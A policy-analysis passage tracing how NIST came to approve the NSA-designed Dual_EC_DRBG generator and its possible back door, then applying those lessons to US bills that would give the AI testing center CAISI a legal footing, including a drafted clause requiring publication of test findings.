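Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, which appear in the published standard. In each round it calculates sQ and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It also calculates sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number. Normally, seeing the output doesn't help anyone find sP. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P by adding Q to itself e times, and kept a note of e. That person can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by e:

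e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. With a 256-bit coordinate, the generator holds back 16 bits, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. Everyone else sees only P and Q and can't tell whether anyone knows e.

### From a banking committee to a federal standard

The NSA first took the algorithm to a banking standards committee and to the International Organization for Standardization. Few academic cryptographers belonged to either. In his slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey of NIST, who helped write the agency's later standard, recalled that the banking committee's documents were not public and that academic feedback was hard to get. NIST based its standard on the committee's work. Kostyuk and Landau regard this sequence as a deliberate way to avoid early scrutiny.

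Warnings still reached NIST. The fullest account of them is in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which contains separate reports by seven outside experts. In October 2004 NIST staff asked where P and Q came from and heard that the NSA had said "not to talk about it". By 2005 members of the banking committee knew that P and Q could hide a back door. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was measurably biased, a basic fault in a random number generator. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) adds that the generator was much slower than the alternatives.

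NIST could have fixed the bias by making the generator hold back more bits. This would also have closed the back door, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

The NSA argued that the algorithm should stay because the Defense Department already had devices that used it and needed certification. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review, thought this argument very weak. Two devices can exchange messages even if they generate their random numbers differently, so NIST could have allowed other points without making devices incompatible. NIST did add an optional method for choosing new points, but the standard recommended the NSA's and required them for certification. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes Kelsey as saying that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used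 any other points.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed a cryptography conference how someone who knew the relationship between P and Q could predict the output, but they did not show that anyone knew it. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier was puzzled that the NSA had insisted on an algorithm whose possible trap door was "public, and rather obvious". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. Its staff later told the reviewers that they had considered whether there was a trap door, when they should have considered whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one.

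The news stories of September 2013 drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. No public document shows that the NSA kept e, but the reviewers who examined the mathematics had little doubt. Edward Felten of Princeton thought a trap door "highly likely", and Ronald Rivest of MIT thought it almost certain.

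Within the month, NIST advised against using the algorithm. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST issued a draft standard without the algorithm in April 2014 and the final version in June 2015, almost eight years after the conference warning.

By then the algorithm was in commercial products. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software toolkit, though the blog post *The strange story of “Extended Random”* says that RSA "sort of denies this". The network equipment maker Juniper also used the algorithm. In 2012 a group linked to the Chinese government changed the constants in Juniper's software, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kostyuk and Landau, which let someone other than the NSA use the back door to read the traffic.

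### What the law required

NIST's dependence on the NSA began in the 1970s, when NIST's predecessor asked for proposals for the first federal encryption standard. It had no cryptographers to judge them, so the NSA did. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress made the civilian agency responsible for standards on government systems that don't handle national security information, but told it to draw on the NSA's "technical advice and assistance".

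Congress had given the NSA an advisory role, and the two agencies had to decide what that meant. Their 1989 memorandum set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review security techniques before NIST disclosed them publicly. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might then go to the President. NIST could not act in the meantime, so the memorandum gave the NSA something close to a veto.

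The effect was clearest with the Clipper chip in the early 1990s. Clipper used a secret NSA encryption method, and government agencies would have held copies of the keys. Two of the 320 public comments on the proposed standard were favorable. NIST approved the standard anyway in 1994, after the NSA members of the working group overrode the NIST members. Few outsiders knew of the disagreement, so NIST took the blame for a decision its own experts had opposed.

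A 2002 law kept NIST's duty to consult the NSA and other agencies. A 2010 memorandum also kept the advance review, but the clause no longer blocked NIST from acting during a dispute. The duty to consult was still in force during the 2014 review, when Representative Alan Grayson was trying to remove it. The law required NIST to seek the NSA's views but not to follow them, so it can't explain why NIST kept a suspicious algorithm.

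### What the 2014 review recommended

After NIST's director requested a review, the agency's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked the seven experts for help. They found the NIST staff candid, and none of them concluded that NIST had knowingly approved a back door. Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had deferred extensively to the NSA. Overworked staff had concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood and left the elliptic curves to the NSA, whose staff knew the most about them. Dividing work this way is sensible among colleagues with the same goal, but the NSA's intelligence side stood to gain from a weakness in the standard.

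The experts could not rule out worse explanations. Preneel, who had not seen the original records, wrote that he could not tell whether the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or NIST had been complicit. NIST could not give the experts its communications with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed them, so an agency under suspicion decided when the investigators could see some of the evidence.

The experts largely agreed on the main remedy. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use more outside specialists, and be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. It also told NIST's leaders to review the agency's required dealings with the NSA and seek changes to any that hindered its independent work. Rivest suggested starting with a team of about 40 cryptographers, and wanted all communications with the NSA about standards to be in writing and public.

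They disagreed about how much distance NIST should keep from the NSA. Preneel thought that NIST should ideally have no duty to coordinate with it. Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought it would be shortsighted to give up the NSA's knowledge, and wanted NIST to take conflicts to the White House. Ellen Richey of Visa advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. The history supports Richey's advice, since the 1989 memorandum already allowed such appeals, and Kostyuk and Landau judge that the Defense Department would almost always have won them.

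NIST (2015) responded to the committee with an additional $6 million for cryptography and related security work. It promised to revise its memorandum with the NSA and to publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also created an appeals process, but only for complaints that NIST had not followed its procedures. Rules issued in 2016 required written proposals and committed NIST to naming the NSA as the designer of anything the NSA contributed.

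By 2019 the number of cryptographers had more than tripled, and five or six guest researchers came each year, though this was probably still well short of Rivest's 40. The reforms seem to have restored much of the lost trust. When NIST asked for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries, though Daniel Bernstein, a longtime critic, still suspected a back channel to the NSA.

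### Whether to split the NSA

The other possible remedy was to change the NSA itself. The agency collects foreign communications, which is easier when encryption is weak, and protects government systems, which requires strong encryption. In December 2013, a five-member group appointed by President Obama to review surveillance proposed making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department.

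The group's main reason was that staff who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to repair it. It also thought that companies and researchers would trust a purely defensive agency more. NIST's history gives some support to this. For years the NSA had filled its main seat on the joint working group with someone from the intelligence side. In September 1997 the technical director of the NSA's defensive arm became co-chair, and around the same time NIST began an open international competition for a new encryption standard. The NSA did not enter a design. The new co-chair may have helped bring about the open competition, but so did pressure from industry, which needed strong encryption for the internet.

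Opponents of a split could argue that defenders learn from attackers. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of the first federal encryption standard without explaining why. Academics later discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the changes protected against it. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. The review group accepted that attackers and defenders needed to share knowledge, but thought they could do so from separate agencies.

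The administration did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA instead announced that it would merge its defensive and intelligence directorates into a single operations directorate. Its director, Michael Rogers, argued that the two groups worked on the same networks and that separating them hindered that work. Critics worried that companies would be less willing to report flaws to an organization that might exploit them. The agency set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, but the NSA director still oversaw both it and the intelligence work.

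A split would have given NIST a safer adviser, but the new agency would still have answered to the Defense Secretary, and NIST would still have lacked the ability to recognize bad advice.

### What carries over to AI testing

NIST was a civilian agency with legal authority over the standard, but neither fact helped when it could not check what the NSA told it. CAISI faces the same problem when a test depends on the NSA's secrets, unless someone else with the clearance and skill can give a second opinion.

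A tester can get a second opinion from outside its own staff. NIST wasn't sure it had enough expertise to lead the encryption competition that began in 1997, so it let cryptographers around the world attack one another's designs in public. The winning entry, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the NSA later approved for classified information. Relying on outside experts is safer when they come from several places and have reasons to find one another's mistakes. This is harder to arrange for AI tests that involve weapons secrets, because few people are allowed to see the evidence. The Energy Department's laboratories could provide a second opinion on some of these tests, but the laboratories are also part of the government's security establishment.

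The comparison with military buyers is weaker. The NSA had a conflict of interest over Dual_EC_DRBG because it collects intelligence and stood to gain from a flaw in products that other people used. A department that buys a faulty AI model is itself harmed by the fault, so it has some reason to want an honest test. It is more likely to hurry a test or play down a bad result than to plant a weakness. The two conflicts overlap when an intelligence agency wants a model for hacking. The NSA also used a buyer's argument when it cited the devices already in service.

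Outsiders were also better placed to catch the problem in cryptography than they would be in AI testing. Shumow and Ferguson could demonstrate the danger using only the published standard. The NSA's benchmark for AI models, on which NIST is only consulted, is classified, so outside researchers have nothing comparable to examine.

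## Bills that would give AI testers a legal footing

NIST deferred to the NSA when it approved the NSA's algorithm, even though NIST had statutory backing. CAISI has no such backing, and a body without it is easy to dissolve. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, a departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telecom companies.

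Several bills would establish CAISI in law, and another would start a separate testing program in the Energy Department. None had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed by then.

### The main proposals

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, deals most directly with CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on June 18, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish the center inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. The entire section establishing the center would expire five years after enactment.

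Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that a House rule stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, now $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's 15-person limit on technical experts hired outside normal pay rules.

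Under the committee's text of the bill, the Commerce Secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST but is not required to, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would cover only moves within the Commerce Department.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft in June. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let the center collect fees from industry. CAISI would be in the Commerce Department but outside NIST. It would license private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

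The full draft never became a bill, but on July 23 its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would give the licensing work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The Canary Institute post calls this official "an at-will appointee with no budget". The Commerce Secretary would make the appointment without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money.

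The same bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on those grounds. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Testers in the department would then have a superior who could act on a bad result but would not have to.

Two other bills are more modest. S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would create a center in NIST mainly to develop voluntary testing practices, and have NIST and the Energy Department run a joint program of test facilities. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would also keep the center in NIST. The bill would authorize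 $10 million for 2027 and nothing for later years, and the center would lapse after six years.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stronger bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a classified Energy Department testing program. They would have to hand over the system's code, weights and training data on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

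The Senate bill still would not let the Energy Department stop a dangerous release. The ban applies only to developers that refuse to take part or withhold material, so a developer that cooperates fully may release a model that does badly in testing. The bill also does not clearly require testing to finish before release. It has one advantage over the EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems. It defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company, with no exception for the Defense Department.

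### Overlaps and copied text

The bills overlap considerably. H.R. 9363 and H.R. 8516 would each add a section numbered 5304 to the same 2021 law and create a testing center in NIST, so Congress could not sensibly pass both as written. Obernolte sponsors H.R. 9363, the newer bill, and cosponsors H.R. 8516, which suggests that H.R. 9363 would replace that part of H.R. 8516.

The Great American AI Act draft combined pieces of several other proposals. Its research title includes the joint test facilities, international coalitions, public datasets and prize competitions of S. 3952, and much of its education section resembles H.R. 8516. The FRONTIER Act then dropped most of these additions. In the Senate, a draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has an AI risk title with section headings that match the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, including "Obligation to participate". Blackburn also cosponsors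 S. 3952, which makes testing voluntary. Sponsors have evidently borrowed from one another, but there is no sign that Congress has formally merged any of the five proposals.

A separate Senate negotiation could overtake them all. Sources cited by Ashley Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) considered a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Negotiators were discussing whether to make companies show that they take reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol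 Hill*). In November other lawmakers proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*), which might restore some of what the 2025 memo ended.

### The seven protections, bill by bill

The table compares the five proposals. The column for the Great American AI Act draft follows its sponsors' summary.

| Protection | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 | S. 2938 |
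|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Commerce Secretary appoints; no limit on removal | Commerce Secretary appoints; no limit on removal | Silent | NIST director or a designee leads; no limit on removal | Silent |
| Reporting line | Commerce Secretary; may write directly to White House bodies; yearly report to Congress | Commerce Secretary | NIST director | NIST director; yearly report to Congress | Energy Secretary; yearly plan to Congress |
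| Budget | $20 million a year authorized, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year authorized, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum for the center | $10 million authorized for 2027 | Silent |
| Access | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers, through private verifiers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, including weights and training data |
| Publication | Optional | Required of developers, not of CAISI | Required for some guidance, not for findings | No duty to publish findings | Silent; the developer gets a report |
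| Duty to respond | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Placement | Commerce, in NIST | Commerce, outside NIST | Commerce, in NIST | Commerce, in NIST | Energy |

None of the five bills limits when the tester's director can be fired, and strong limits may no longer be possible. According to the Canary Institute post, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. If that ruling applies to a center director, courts might strike down a clause that allows dismissal only for misconduct. Congress could still copy the milder rule that covers the Pentagon's test director and require whoever dismisses the head of CAISI to tell Congress why.

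None of the bills guarantees a budget either. An authorization permits future spending, but Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. The fees in the Great American AI Act draft come closest to providing a secure income, because they would not depend wholly on that yearly decision. They would make CAISI rely on the industry it oversees, but that is less of a worry if the law sets the fee and a company can't reduce it by complaining about a test.

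H.R. 9363 would make publication optional but leave the decision to the center's director, who "may" publish any evaluation. A White House official who ordered the director not to publish would be overriding a choice that Congress had given to the director. The director could still give in, since the Secretary can fire the director, but the order would be harder to defend before a congressional committee.

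However, the same bill's confidentiality clause would bar CAISI from publishing information from a company without the company's consent. A developer that gave CAISI early access might argue that the results reveal such information and try to block the report. The makers of Chinese open-weight models could not make that argument, because CAISI can download those models without permission. The bill could therefore reinforce the recent pattern, in which CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models and very little on American ones.

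H.R. 8516 would instead hold the center to policies under a 2007 law meant to keep officials from suppressing or distorting the findings of civilian government scientists. It would also let staff report violations anonymously. This is a useful addition, but the 2007 law was already in force when officials told CAISI to stop issuing reports.

H.R. 9363 would also end CAISI's exclusion from meetings by requiring the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it runs on AI policy. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The bill would give buyers a formal role too, by requiring the director to consult the Defense Secretary and the intelligence agencies, and to coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence on which AI systems the center covers. Consultation is reasonable, as long as the law makes clear that the center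 can ignore the advice. Coordinating on coverage is riskier, because an agency that wanted to keep a kind of model away from the testers could argue for narrower coverage.

No bill bars the tester's staff from working on purchases. S. 3952 and the Great American AI Act draft have provisions on temporary outside fellows. Under the draft, fellows would have to certify that they will not perform inherently governmental functions, which usually include awarding contracts, but regular employees would not have to. H.R. 9363 calls for recommendations on borrowing staff from other departments. Without further rules, a Defense Department analyst could spend a year testing a model at CAISI and then return to the office that is buying it. The center would lose little expertise if borrowed staff were barred from working on contracts for the same model during the loan and for a year afterward.

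S. 3952 comes closest to separating testers from buyers, perhaps by accident. It would let only the company and CAISI see the company's confidential material, so the NSA could not use CAISI to study a rival developer's secrets. But the same rule might stop CAISI from showing the material to a cleared scientist who could check CAISI's work. In the joint test program, only the company and NIST could see confidential material, although the Energy Department would help run the program and might own the building.

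### Public testers or private verifiers

The licensing plan could move some of the testing out of government. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a market of licensed verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a testing industry from scratch.

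Hadfield may be right about invention, since small private groups already do some of the best work in the field. But private verification mainly addresses the developer's conflict of interest. It does less about the military buyer's, because CAISI, together with national security agencies and others, would decide what counts as acceptable risk. A private firm would also need clearances to grade a test like the one in the guided weapon example. And each large developer would hire its own verifier, so CAISI would have to watch for firms that win business by being lenient.

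### Which department should house the tester?

Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Gold's CNN report also lists the White House as a possible destination. Representative Khanna has called for a new federal agency.

The argument for leaving CAISI in Commerce is its access to developers. All five leading American developers have agreements with it, and none has to worry that the tester also wants its model for military use. The drawbacks are Commerce's limited classified knowledge and its commitment to economic growth. The Great American AI Act draft would take CAISI out of NIST, which might give its director higher rank in disputes with other agencies. But the move would also take CAISI away from NIST's scientific review procedures, which H.R. 9363 would require it to follow for its publications.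 Those procedures give a director some protection against an official who wants to rewrite a finding.

The Department of Energy is the strongest rival because it has scientists cleared to see nuclear secrets, some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and experience with classified testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's expertise but predicts that civil liberties advocates and industry will question why an energy agency, rather than an independent commission, should control access to the market.

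The department's conflicts are at least as serious as Commerce's. It builds nuclear weapons, and a laboratory that designs them may welcome a model that is good at weapons physics. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners' products. It has recently withheld drafts and data from the nuclear safety board, so there is little reason to expect it to welcome an outsider checking its AI tests.

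The Defense Department knows the most about military uses and, through the NSA, about hacking. But putting CAISI there would remove the separation that civilian placement provides, and the Grok case suggests that warnings carry less weight when the department wants the product. The State Department wants far fewer models for its own use, and its experience would help in dealing with foreign testing institutes, such as in disputes like the one over Britain's access to Mythos 5.1. However, it has much less experience with technical testing and might be reluctant to publish a finding that upset an ally or hurt American AI exports.

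A White House office would be close to every decision and could demand cooperation from other departments. It would also be the easiest to silence, because presidents can usually reorganize their own staff without Congress. An AI tester there could warn the President privately but would struggle to warn anyone else, because White House advisers often decline to testify and the public-records law doesn't cover units that only advise the President.

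A standalone agency would have no parent department that buys weapons or promotes exports, so it is the cleanest design in theory. The Canary Institute post cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and has lasted about 60 years because Congress gave it duties and funding in law. The nuclear safety board is a less encouraging precedent, since vacancies left it with one member out of five. A new AI agency would also have to hire staff, obtain clearances and renegotiate access with developers, which could take years.

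For the next few years, the best choice is probably to keep CAISI in Commerce and give it a legal right to use the Energy Department's laboratories and cleared scientists. S. 3952 already contains part of this arrangement. The law would need to let CAISI decide the findings, so that Energy could supply evidence but not block a report. A standalone agency would be safer in the long run, especially if testing becomes compulsory and developers can no longer withdraw their cooperation when the tester moves to another agency.

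### A publication clause and how to evade it

Since all five proposals lack a duty to publish findings, it is worth seeing how hard one is to write. A first attempt might read:

> The director shall publish a report on each frontier model within 30 days of completing its evaluation. The director may put in a secret annex any detail that would endanger national security, and shall send the annex to the intelligence committees of Congress.

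Suppose CAISI receives a model on March 1. By March 20, its testers have found that engineers with ordinary training can use it to design a guided weapon in a week. The developer plans to release the model on March 31, and the Defense Department wants it in use by April 30. A senior official would prefer not to hear about any problems before then.

The official's simplest option is to keep the evaluation incomplete. The director can call the March result preliminary and order another round of tests. When the developer updates the model in April, testing starts again, so the 30 days never begin.

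If someone insists on a report, almost all of it can go in the annex. The public version might contain only the true statement that the center tested the model for several national security risks and gave its results to the appropriate officials. The Defense Department could also classify the questions it supplied for the test, then argue that any result based on them is secret too.

The official could also give the job to someone else. The clause binds the director of CAISI, so a test by the NSA or a contractor would produce no public report. Or the director could miss the deadline, since the clause sets no consequence for doing so. The Defense and Energy Departments have both been late with reports they owed to Congress or an oversight board.

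A tighter version would close most of these gaps:

> Any federal body that tests a frontier model, or has a contractor test it, shall publish a report within 45 days of first receiving the model, even if testing continues. The report shall give the model's name and version, the dangers tested for, and whether the testers had enough time and access. For each danger it shall state one result: serious help, no serious help, or not yet known. The report may have a secret annex, which shall contain none of these facts and only details that would help someone cause serious harm, with a written reason for each. The annex shall go to the intelligence committees on the day the report is published. No official outside the testing body may change or delay the report. If the report is late, the body's senior career scientist shall send the latest draft to the committees within two days.

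In the example, the report would now be due on April 15, two weeks after the public release and two weeks before the military's target date. The official could not wait for a final result, hide the main finding or pass the test to the NSA. Attackers would learn that the model gives serious help with guided weapons, which is a real drawback, but not which questions to ask. The developer would have had since March to add safeguards.

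The clause needs an exception for unreleased models, because it would otherwise force CAISI to reveal a product that its developer had not announced. The report on an unreleased model could go to the committees on day 45 and become public as soon as anyone outside the company starts to use the model. The armed forces and intelligence agencies should count as outside users, because otherwise an edition built only for national security customers, like Claude Gov, might never have a public report.

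Officials could still get around the clause. A director who fears dismissal could choose "not yet known" every time, and an official could keep the time limit from starting by declining to receive a model. A yearly public count of models that developers offered but the center did not test, and of results still unknown after six months, would reveal both practices.

The larger difficulty is that developers may refuse to share models if they know that bad results will become public. This is a fair argument for the optional publication in H.R. 9363, which relies on voluntary agreements, but a much weaker one for a bill like S. 2938, which requires developers to take part. Congress could also start with models that a federal agency wants to buy and make consent to publication a condition of the contract, so that a company that refused would lose the sale.
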